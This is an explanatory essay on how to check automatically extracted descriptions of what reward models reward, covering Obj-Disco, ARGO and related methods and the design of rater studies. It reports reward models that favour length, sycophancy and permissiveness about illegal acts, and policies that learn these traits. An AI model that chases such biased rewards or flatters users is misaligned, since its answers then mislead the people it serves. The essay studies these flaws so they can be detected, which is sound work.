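# Human evaluation of automatically extracted reward objectives: design and reliability

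## Reward models, extracted objectives and why people are asked to check them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Developers use reward models to train language models such as chatbots. People cannot grade every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use the reward model to grade answers instead. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

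Each human comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the person preferred and a response $y^-$ that the person did not. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training loss for a reward model $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, here the modelled probability that a person prefers $y^+$. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred response's score above the other one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A single score therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

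The policy then trains on a reward with two parts, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, write as

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second part is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$. The first part carries the signal about which answers are good.

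That signal is hard to interpret because a response that outscores another usually differs in many ways at once. It may be longer, more confident, better laid out and perhaps more accurate, and the score does not separate these differences. Even careful developers are surprised by what their models reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts). *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied a Skywork reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time. On some kinds of prompt, the model often gave the same answer a higher score when it had three spaces between the words.

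Reading the human comparisons would not be enough to establish what a reward model favours either. A reward model is trained from a general language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favour to that language model. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data.

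Several groups have therefore built methods that describe in plain language what a reward model rewards. An extracted objective is a short, automatically produced description of this kind, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

### Obj-Disco

Chen and colleagues' method, Obj-Disco, extracts objectives from a finished training run. It needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. In the runs with open-source reward models and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the checkpoints came from steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500. Every checkpoint answers the same prompt, and the answers in order form a response trajectory. In one example, the prompt is a Reddit post about drunk neighbours. The first checkpoint's summary mentions only that the writer wants an idea for a sign on the neighbours' door. The last checkpoint's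 summary adds the noise on the fire escape and the request for a graphic to print out. Obj-Disco labels this trend "Enhance response completeness".

The central assumption is that a few such phrases, suitably weighted, can stand in for the reward model:

$$r_\phi(x,y) \approx w_1\,\hat r_{n_1}(x,y) + w_2\,\hat r_{n_2}(x,y) + \dots + w_k\,\hat r_{n_k}(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Each $n_i$ is a phrase, and $\hat r_{n_i}(x,y)$ is a score for how well the response $y$ meets it. The paper states the approximation more generally, for any simple function of the scores, but uses this linear form in most experiments. Negative weights are unnecessary because an objective that lowers the reward can be reworded as its opposite. The scores come from an automated judge, a language model prompted with the phrase, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) and a few graded example answers. If a new objective has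 no rubric or examples, another language-model call writes them.

There are too many possible phrases to search them all, so Obj-Disco builds its set one objective at a time. It works like matching pursuit, an older technique that approximates a signal by repeatedly adding the component that best explains what remains. With the paper's default settings, each round goes as follows.

1. The method draws 100 prompts at random. For each it computes the squared gap between the true reward and the current approximation, averaged over the checkpoints, and it keeps the 25 prompts with the largest gap.
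2. A proposer model receives the response trajectories for these prompts in batches of three, along with the objectives already found. For each batch it writes two candidate phrases of at most ten words.
3. The method refits the approximation with each candidate added and selects the candidate that reduces the error most. It fits the weights on the earlier checkpoints and measures the error on the last one, so that a candidate has to hold up on later behaviour.
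4. The selected candidate faces two automated checks. One asks whether a small panel of automated judges, given the description, comes within a set distance of the method's own scores. The other asks whether the average score across the checkpoints follows a simple curve: a straight line, a logarithm, a power law that levels off, or an exponential approach to a ceiling.

A candidate that fails either check is discarded, and the next round begins with the set unchanged. The user chooses $k$, and the loop ends when the set holds $k$ objectives.

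In one case study Chen and colleagues trained a small policy against a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. A run of Obj-Disco returned this set, with its weights:

- "Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses" (0.35)
- "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08)
- "Increase response length and verbosity" (0.27)

The weights are regression coefficients and need not add up to one. If a response's verbosity score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its predicted reward rises by about 0.19. The same rise in permissiveness adds about 0.06. The objective a developer would most want to know about has the smallest weight.

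Another run on the same reward model returned a different set of objectives: informativeness and detail (0.71) and the provision of explicit personal or sensitive details (0.11). An automated judge flagged at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 Obj-Disco runs, compared with 44.1% for the best competing method, which chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives, and 0% for asking a language model for a complete set in one go. The lead over the fixed list was not statistically significant. A user who runs Obj-Disco once therefore has a fair chance of getting a list without the misaligned objective, and cannot tell from the list alone that it is missing. Chen and colleagues looked through samples from the final checkpoint to confirm that the misaligned behaviour was there, which is reassuring, but this was an informal check by the people who built the method.

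The paper's main automated measure of success is Model-Fit. Chen and colleagues train a second policy from the same start, using the extracted objectives $\hat R$ as its reward in place of the original reward $R^*$, and then compare how the two policies score under the original:

$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the policy trained on } \hat R}{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the policy trained on } R^*}$$

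A value near 1 means that training on the extracted objectives achieved about as much true reward as training on the true reward itself. Unlike the two baseline methods, Obj-Disco consistently passed 0.9, both with open-source reward models and in controlled tests that used a reward built from three known objectives.

This is good evidence that the objectives carry usable signal, but the paper's claim that the method captures over 90% of reward behaviour seems too strong. The ratio doesn't account for the policy's score before training. Suppose the untrained policy averages 8, the policy trained on the true reward averages 10 and the policy trained on the extracted objectives averages 9. Model-Fit is then 0.9, yet the extracted objectives account for only half of the improvement. The zero point of a reward model's scale is also arbitrary, so adding a constant to every score would change the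 ratio without changing the model's preferences.

The second gap, which matters more for human evaluation, is that Model-Fit tests the objectives as the automated judge applies them, using the rubric and example answers as well as the phrase. If a phrase described accuracy but its rubric in practice rewarded detail, the policy could still do well on Model-Fit, while a person who read only the phrase would misunderstand what was being rewarded.

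### Rubrics and principles

Obj-Disco depends on saved checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have and which are costly to store for very large models. OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) does without them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a whole rubric that makes an automated judge choose between responses as the reward model does. They minimise

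$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{KL}(p_{\text{reward}},\ p_{\text{judge}, q})\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a rubric, $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's probability of preferring the first of two responses to a prompt, and $p_{\text{judge}, q}$ is the judge's probability of the same preference when it uses $q$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and their pairs of responses. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

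The search uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes rubrics. The writer samples a batch of candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to pairs of responses. Each rubric is scored by how well the judge's verdicts agree with the reward model. An update then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely, and the record of earlier attempts is added to the writer's next prompt.

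Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models, one fitted to the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one to those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first ranked relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, calling such deliverables "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for taking the user's premise as valid. The expert rubric stressed direct answers and factual discipline. If the first rubric is accurate, it is a useful warning about what a policy would learn from that reward model.

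It is harder to tell how accurate the rubrics are. On data held out from training, rubrics for the first population reached an accuracy of about 76% when ARGO trained on the reward model's labels, and about 64% when it trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think that the reward model smooths over noise in individual choices and so gives a cleaner target. That is plausible, but they don't say whether each group of rubrics was also scored against its own kind of label. If it was, noisy labels would lower the second figure whatever the quality of the rubrics. Even a rubric at 76% disagrees with its target on about one comparison in four, and guessing would give 50%. The post also gives no figure for the same judge working without a rubric, so it is difficult to know how much of the 76% comes from the rubric's text. Sodhi and colleagues report no human check of the rubrics.

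The idea of testing a description by handing it to a language model is older than either method. In 2024 Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, proposed compressing a set of human comparisons into a short list of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a language model gives feedback according to them. The inverse problem is to find the list $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that lets a language model $M$ best reconstruct the original preferences $p_o$:

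$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

The algorithm prompts a language model to explain individual comparisons, groups similar explanations, and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining explanation predicts the recorded choices and discards those that do not help predict them.

Findeis and colleagues took human-annotated comparisons and flipped every label, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. A language model without principles agreed with the flipped labels 27% of the time. With the extracted principles, which GPT-4o had written, agreement rose to 66%. But when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the same principles, it did no better than chance. Agreement therefore measures a description together with the model that applies it, and a person applying the same description could get a different result.

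### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly changed the source of the candidate descriptions and the tests they must pass. One line of work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent data with a small number of active features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies one inside a reward model and has GPT-4o describe each feature based on the texts that activate it.

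Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, train theirs on the differences between paired responses in preference datasets. A language model describes each feature from five pairs with high activations. A second language model then uses the description to mark which response in other pairs shows the feature more, and the description is kept only if those marks correlate with the feature's actual values. A regression estimates which features predict the human choice. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, a response that refuses the request has a win rate 31 percentage points lower. Like Inverse Constitutional AI, the method explains the human data but does not show what a reward model learns from them.

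Another line of work edits responses and measures how the reward model's score changes. Wang and colleagues use a language model to suggest possible biases, then use other models to rewrite responses into pairs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the suspected feature. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers it on average and an automated judge, used as a proxy for human preferences, does not. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 met both criteria with statistically significant results.

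He and colleagues turn the same kind of edit into training data. Their explainer model proposes behaviours that might explain why one response scores higher than another. The method adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the explainer learns to prefer proposals for which both edits move the score in the expected direction. The results suggest that sensible-sounding descriptions are often wrong. For one reward model, both edits moved the score as expected for 32% of a Qwen3-4B explainer's proposals before this training and 48% after it. No combination of explainer and reward model in their main comparison exceeded 50%. Some failures will be due to clumsy edits, but probably not all of them.

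### Why people come into it

A language model writes the descriptions in all of these methods, and in most of them a language model also judges their quality.

| Method | What writes the descriptions | What tests them automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | Fit to the reward, using GPT-4o-mini's scores; a panel of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano |
| ARGO (Sodhi and colleagues) | A language model trained for the task | An automated judge's agreement with the reward model |
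| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o | A language model's agreement with the recorded human choices |
| What's In My Human Feedback? (Movva and colleagues) | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini's marks, compared with the feature's values |
| Bias search (Wang and colleagues) | A language model | The reward model's scores on edited pairs; Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human judgement |
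| RewardExplainer (He and colleagues) | A language model first trained on GPT-4o's explanations | The reward model's scores on edited responses |

Obj-Disco's procedure is the most circular. By default, GPT-4o-mini proposes the phrase describing an objective, scores responses against it, and is one of the two models whose scores decide whether the phrase is interpretable. If it interprets "specificity" differently from how people do, it will probably do so at all three stages, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this. Chen and colleagues define an interpretable objective by the scores a human evaluator would give based on its description. They use automated judges instead because human scoring is expensive, and they acknowledge that such judges can be inaccurate and biased.

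The substitution matters more because developers are meant to read an extracted objective and act on it. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a run of Obj-Disco returned an objective about giving more detail on illegal activities. They replaced it with an objective for reducing harmful advice and retrained the policy, and ten further runs found no misaligned objective. A developer who misunderstands the phrase describing an objective, or trusts a wrong one, will repair the wrong thing.

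Human checks are nevertheless limited. Wang and colleagues finished by manually removing duplicates and candidates that they did not judge undesirable to humans. Movva and colleagues recruited three outside machine-learning researchers, who rated 41 of 47 features helpful and all 47 interpretable. The unanimous result comes from only three specialists, and a clear description can still be false. Chen and colleagues went further, running three studies on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants picked the objective that matched a set of response trajectories, chose which policy's response most resembled a reference, and scored responses with the kind of rubric that the automated judge had used.

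## Decide what the raters can confirm

Suppose an automated method returns the objective "increase response detail" and most raters approve of it. A researcher might take their approval as support for any of four claims:

1. People understand the objective.
2. People apply it to responses as the automated judge does.
3. Scores on the objective predict the reward.
4. Changing the property changes the reward, or changes the policy that trains on it.

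Raters can test whether people understand a phrase and whether they apply it as the judge does. Because raters never see the reward, they can't tell whether the objective predicts or affects it, and they could approve of the objective just as much if the reward model favoured the opposite.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two open-source reward models, only one of which had trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward with the others held constant. Harmlessness lowered the reward by an estimated 0.85 points in the model without that training and raised it by 2.09 points in the model with it. A rater who finds "increase harmlessness" a sensible description would presumably accept it for both models.

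### What raters can test directly

A researcher can test whether raters understand a phrase without using the reward model. The researcher shows them the phrase and pairs of responses in which one plainly has more of the property, asks which response in each pair fits the phrase better, and compares their choices with the known answers. Less obvious pairs can show whether the phrase is ambiguous. For example, "detail" is ambiguous if half the raters take it to mean more facts and half take it to mean a longer explanation of the same facts, even if everyone finds the phrase easy to read.

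People might all read a phrase the same way and still differ from the automated judge, which also works from a rubric and graded examples. The test here compares human and automated scores for the same responses. Chen and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of an interpretable objective:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r_n(x,y) - s_h(x,y\mid n)|\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

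Here $T$ is the number of checkpoints, $\hat r_n$ is the method's own score for objective $n$, and $s_h$ is the score an evaluator gives after reading the description. The average is over prompts and each checkpoint's responses to them. In Obj-Disco's automated check, $\epsilon$ is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the panel of automated judges supplies $s_h$ for 50 samples. In a human test, raters would supply $s_h$.

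Raters and the judge could agree perfectly about which responses are more polite even if politeness had no effect on the reward, so their agreement would not show that the reward depends on politeness.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will probably produce explanations that sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did.

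For an extracted objective, the narrower, practical question is whether the description matches what the reward model rewards. This concerns the model's behaviour more than its internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring the reasoning from the behaviour requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, but a developer can often do without it because the policy learns from the scores alone. However, a description that matches the scores on familiar responses may fail on unfamiliar ones.

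Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that human judgement of an explanation's quality play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems right about asking raters whether they approve of an explanation, but it does not rule out every use of human answers. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's decision. Applied to reward models, raters would read the objective and two responses and predict which response scored higher. They would not have to judge whether the objective is accurate, because the researcher would check their predictions against the actual scores. A second group should make the same predictions without the objective, because anyone can guess that a correct, courteous answer will usually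 beat a rude, wrong one.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. For the same reason, a study in which developers work faster with a list of extracted objectives would be weak evidence that the list is faithful.

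Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input. They suggest measuring it perhaps for particular tasks or kinds of input, but leave the details open. Later work on reward models offers several possible measures: how well a description predicts rewards on new responses, how much the reward changes when someone edits the described property, and how much reward a policy earns after training on the description. These measures can give different results for the same objective.

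### Fit on held-out responses

The simplest reward-side test is to check whether scores on the objective predict the reward for responses that were not used to extract the objective. ARGO's accuracies of 76% and 64% come from this kind of test. The test should compare responses to the same prompt, because training a reward model on pairs does not determine how its rewards compare across prompts.

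Raters can score the responses themselves. If the judge's scores predict the reward and human scores do not, the phrase probably leaves out something that the judge gets from its rubric or examples.

Chen and colleagues describe the last checkpoint as a held-out test set, but Obj-Disco also uses it to choose between candidates, up to 18 per round with the default settings. The chosen candidate will tend to look better on the data used to select it than on fresh data. A stricter test would set aside some prompts before the method proposes, selects or weights anything.

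Even a clean test measures only correlation. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting. Positive responses would get higher rewards on average even if the reward model were insensitive to sentiment. New responses from the same source would have the same pattern, so the correlation would also appear in held-out data.

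Regression on several features at once helps only when the features vary separately. Revel and colleagues drop any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeds 5, which means that the other features explain more than 80% of its variation. This keeps the estimates stable, but it can't show which of two overlapping features the reward model responds to, because the one that stays in the regression may be credited with the effects of both.

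### When two properties rise together

In an invented example, a policy's answers to a prompt go from 2 facts in 50 words to 4 facts in 100 words to 6 facts in 150 words over three checkpoints, and the reward goes from 1 to 2 to 3. An automated method proposes "more detail" and "greater length". Raters look at the response trajectory and endorse both, and they are right that both increased. Half the number of facts predicts the reward perfectly, as does the number of words divided by 50 or any weighted average of the two.

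To separate them, the researcher edits the middle answer in two ways. One edit pads it to 150 words without adding a fact. The other adds two facts but keeps it at 100 words.

| Response | Facts | Words | Reward if only length counts | Reward if only detail counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answer | 4 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Padded answer | 4 | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| Condensed answer | 6 | 100 | 2 | 3 |

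Scoring the edited answers shows directly whether the reward is for length alone, which having more raters look at the original trajectory would not show. This matters to a developer because rewarding length alone teaches a policy to pad its answers.

When Chen and colleagues ran a version of Obj-Disco that uses only the first and last checkpoints, one run returned "Increase willingness to generate detailed responses" with a weight of 0.90 and "Increase verbosity and repetitive elaboration" with a weight of 0.05. These weights alone are weak evidence that detail matters far more than verbosity, because if the two scores rise together, a regression can move weight from one to the other with little loss of fit.

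### Paired edits and contrastive explanations

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) applies paired edits systematically. A contrastive explanation accounts for a decision by showing what happens when the input changes. The method takes two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model prefers, and edits one of them. The edited response is called a counterfactual if the preference reverses and a semifactual if it doesn't. In the paper's example, where a prompt asks for advice about school exams, making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its reward but the model still prefers it, whereas making it encourage cheating reverses the preference.

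Their method covers 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around those words to make the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected response better. The reward model scores the result. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which its edit reverses the reward model's preference.

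One result suggests that the method detects real properties of the reward models. Only one of the three small reward models in the main experiments had trained on the harmlessness data. On comparisons from that dataset, its pattern of sensitivities differed from the other two models', and harmlessness was among the attributes it responded to most.

The change in score is a better measure for testing an extracted objective than the flip rate, because whether a preference flips also depends on how far apart the two responses' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 will reverse a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 1.0, even though its effect on the score is the same in both cases.

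A bigger concern is whether each edit changed only the named attribute. Jiang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to change that attribute, but also to make the edited response better or worse overall than its rival. In an example about betting on dog fights, edits to the rejected response under five labels (appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance) all argued against the betting and all raised the reward, so they are not evidence of five separate sensitivities. The definition of verbosity covers both how many relevant details a response includes and whether it is too long, so edits under that label could not separate the two. Jiang and colleagues report no human check of the edits.

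Some edits are simple enough that raters don't need to confirm them. In a follow-up, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 cases in which the edit had inserted "the hell" into a response such as "What do you mean?", a change anyone can see. Five reward models preferred the ruder version in 15% to 75% of cases. Raters are needed for edits that are harder to inspect, such as those that add detail or reduce vagueness.

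Raters should see the original and the edited response in random order, without seeing the scores or knowing which property the edit targeted. A general question such as "did anything else change?" will probably not be enough. Reber and colleagues found that reading rewrites helps confirm that the intended property changed but is less effective at catching unintended changes, such as those in grammar or tone. Raters should compare the two responses on each rival property by name, such as clarity, accuracy and politeness, and a program should count the words. If many pairs fail the check, the researcher should report how many, because the remaining pairs may not be typical.

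An edit meant to change one feature can easily change others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs to measure five biases, including a preference for length. Their sample edit for length starts from a sentence saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a mention of cortisol. These additions also make it more specific and more technical, so if a reward model preferred it, length would be only one possible reason.

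Reber and colleagues offer a statistical remedy. They define the effect of a property as the average change in reward when that property alone changes:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are responses identical except that only the first has the property. Language models can't produce such pairs perfectly. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. RATE therefore rewrites each response twice, once to change the property and once to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Typos are corrected in both, so that side effect cancels out.

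The cancellation depends on two assumptions: the side effects are the same in both directions of the rewrite, and their contribution to the reward simply adds to that of the property. The first is reasonable for typos but fails for length when the property is detail, because adding detail usually lengthens a response and removing it usually shortens it. Someone therefore has to hold length fixed deliberately, as in the invented example.

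Additions and removals are also worth testing separately. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by flip rate, once for edits that worsened the preferred response and once for edits that improved the rejected one. Correlations between the two rankings were only weak to moderate, from 0.03 to 0.49, so a reward model that penalises lost detail may give little reward for added detail.

### Retraining on the extracted objectives

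Paired edits show what the reward model responds to, which is not always what the policy learns. A policy learns only from responses it produces, so a reward model that scores triple-spaced text higher, for example, will not teach that habit to a policy that never writes that way. Retraining a policy on the extracted objectives, as Chen and colleagues do for Model-Fit, tests how those objectives affect what a policy learns.

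A good score shows that the objectives, as the judge applies them, are together enough to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. It doesn't show that every objective contributes. Nor would it separate detail from length, because a policy that learns to add detail will usually write longer answers too, and so score well whichever of the two the reward model rewards. To test one objective, a researcher could retrain with and without it and compare the results.

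Chen and colleagues came close to this in their repair experiment, where ten runs of Obj-Disco on the retrained policy found no misaligned objective. At the main case study's detection rate of 58.8%, ten misses in a row would happen by chance about once in 7,000 attempts, so the policy very probably did change. But the experiment both removed one objective and added an opposing one, and the new policy was trained on the judge's scores, not on the original reward model. The result therefore supports the claim that editing the list changes a policy trained on it, but is little evidence of whether the original reward model rewarded the behaviour.

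Raters can compare responses from the two policies and judge whether they differ in the property that the objective names. This helps because two policies can earn the same average reward in different ways. Checking whether the difference affects the reward requires the reward model.

### Ask about the reward model, not the rater's preference

Raters' opinions about which response is better, or whether an objective seems good, are unreliable evidence about the reward model. For each of five biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences on 100 edited pairs, with three judgements per pair, and compared the majority choice with the choices of reward models and automated judges. Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Reward models disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time on list formatting but more than half the time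 on jargon and vagueness. Rater preferences would therefore predict a reward model's choices fairly well on formatting but worse than chance on jargon and vagueness.

Some of the disagreement must come from noise, since a majority of three people is not very stable, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. Across the five biases, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. Reward models also don't reliably reproduce the preferences they were trained on. In Revel and colleagues' study, the reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset gave a higher score to the response people had rejected in 26% of that dataset's pairs.

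Asking raters for their preferences would do the most damage where the method is most valuable. Raters who judged by their own values would reject an unattractive objective such as "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", even though it may be correct, and would accept a pleasant but wrong one such as "improve factual accuracy".

Raters should instead answer a conditional question: "If a system rewarded responses for this property, which of these two would it score higher?" They can answer this without knowing anything about the reward model or liking the property. Their own preferences matter later, once the reward-side tests have confirmed an objective and the developer has to decide whether to keep it.

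| Claim | Human task | Reward-side test |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the objective | Read the phrase and choose the response that fits it better, in pairs with a known answer | None |
| People apply it as the automated judge does | Score the same responses as the judge, using the same description | None; the judge's scores are the comparison |
| Scores on the objective predict the reward | Score new responses, or predict from the phrase which of two earned more | Compare the scores or predictions with actual rewards on held-out responses to the same prompt |
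| Changing the property changes the reward | Check, without seeing the scores, that each edit changed the named property and left its rivals alone | Score both versions and measure the change, separately for additions and removals |
| Changing the property changes the trained policy | Judge whether responses from the two policies differ in the named property | Retrain with and without the objective and score both policies with the original reward model |

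## Run a forced-choice test

In a forced-choice test, a rater has to pick one option from a short list. The researcher then marks the answer right or wrong, or counts how often raters pick each option. Because raters can pick only one option, an agreeable rater can't approve of every objective on the list. The researcher also knows in advance how often a rater who guesses will be right, which is about a quarter of the time with four options.

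The source of the answer key determines what a correct answer shows. Chen and colleagues ran two forced-choice studies of Obj-Disco. In one, they treated the method's own output as the right answer, and in the other, there was no right answer and they only counted votes.

### Identifying an objective from examples

Obj-Disco illustrates each extracted objective with a few response trajectories, because a phrase such as "Enhance response completeness" can be hard to picture. It chooses them from 100 randomly drawn prompts, and gives each trajectory $\xi$ a fidelity score:

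$$\text{fid}(\xi) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_t - f^*(t)\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the automated judge's score for the answer at checkpoint $t$, and $f^*(t)$ is the value at $t$ of the curve Obj-Disco fitted to the average scores. A trajectory that exactly follows the average trend scores 1.

Four examples about the same subject would not be much use, so the method also groups similar trajectories into eight clusters, $P_1$ to $P_8$. It then builds the set of examples $E$ one at a time, always adding the trajectory that most increases

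$$F(E) = 0.5\sum_{\xi \in E}\text{fid}(\xi) + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sqrt{|E \cap P_j|}$$

The first example from a cluster adds 1 to the second sum, but a second example from the same cluster adds only about 0.41. The procedure would choose that second example only if its fidelity score were at least about 0.59 higher than that of the best trajectory from an unused cluster, so the first few examples will usually come from different clusters. A theorem guarantees that this procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of $F$, but it doesn't show that people can learn anything from the examples.

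In the identification study, 20 Mechanical Turk workers made 400 judgements in total. For each judgement, a worker clicked through four response trajectories and chose which of four objectives best described the trend. One option was the extracted objective, and the other three were distractors, wrong options written by GPT-4o-mini. Obj-Disco selected the trajectories for half of the judgements, and the researchers drew them at random for the other half.

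Chen and colleagues found that with selected examples, workers picked the extracted objective 39.9% of the time (± 6.5 percentage points), significantly more often than chance. With random examples, they picked it 25.5% of the time (± 5.8), which is about the chance rate and not significantly above it.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Obj-Disco's selection of examples helps. But the result for random examples raises doubts about the method, because an extracted objective should describe a general change over training, and workers who saw four random trajectories could not tell it from three alternatives. The trend may be too faint to see in so few trajectories. The task is also tiring, since workers have to read 20 responses, one for each of five checkpoints in four trajectories.

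Even selected examples can be confusing. Chen and colleagues illustrate the objective "Provide more concrete examples and details" with a series of five answers about methane-producing microbes. The first answer names three such microbes, the third names one and the last names two. The last answer adds details about where the microbes live, but a worker who counted examples would conclude that the series moved away from the objective.

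A more basic limitation is that the "correct" answer is whatever Obj-Disco extracted. If the reward model rewarded only length and Obj-Disco returned "increase response detail", the method would still select trajectories where detail rises steadily, and the researcher would mark workers correct for noticing this.

Chen and colleagues could have obtained an independent answer key from their controlled experiments, in which they built the reward themselves from three known objectives. For summaries, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. A researcher could let Obj-Disco select examples for its extracted objectives and then ask raters which of several candidates, including the known ones, the policy had been learning. Success on this test would not guarantee success with a real reward model, whose preferences may be harder to put into words.

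### Correcting for guessing

Some of the correct answers in the identification study must have been lucky guesses. The simplest correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or picks at random among the $m$ options. If raters know a share $k$ of the answers, their expected accuracy $p$ is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

For the selected examples, this gives $(0.399 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 20%, with a published margin of error from 11% to 29%. For the random examples, the estimate is below 1%.

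Under this model, workers recognised the objective in about one question in five, even with examples chosen to make it visible. This is a much weaker result than a reader might infer from "39.9% accuracy, significantly above chance".

The model is crude, because a rater who doesn't know the answer can often rule out some of the options. If workers never knew the answer but could rule out two wrong options on 60% of the questions, they would score 50% on those and 25% on the rest, or 40% overall. They would also score 40% if they knew one answer in five and guessed the rest at random, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the published accuracy.

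An average accuracy of 40% could also mean that four workers always recognised the objective and 16 always guessed, or that every worker recognised the same few easy objectives and no one recognised the others. The remedy for the first problem is better instructions, and the remedy for the second is better phrases, so a researcher should report accuracy for each objective and each rater as well as the overall figure.

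### Choosing the distractors

Distractors largely determine how hard an identification task is. Almost anyone could pick "increase response detail" from alternatives about rhyme, swearing and French, but far fewer people could tell it apart from "increase response length".

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the trajectories and the correct objective, and asked it to write distractors unrelated to that objective, avoiding synonyms and similar concepts. This makes the test easier than distinguishing between similar objectives, such as detail and length, which developers usually need to do.

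The prompt also required each distractor to be a plausible description of one response but not of the pattern across all of them. This probably made the task harder, since a worker who read only one response could easily choose wrongly. Chen and colleagues also don't report checking that the distractors were false. Answers that gain detail over training may well become clearer too, and a worker who chose "improve clarity" would then be marked wrong for a true description. A simple safeguard is to have the automated judge score the trajectories on each distractor and discard any whose scores follow the same trend.

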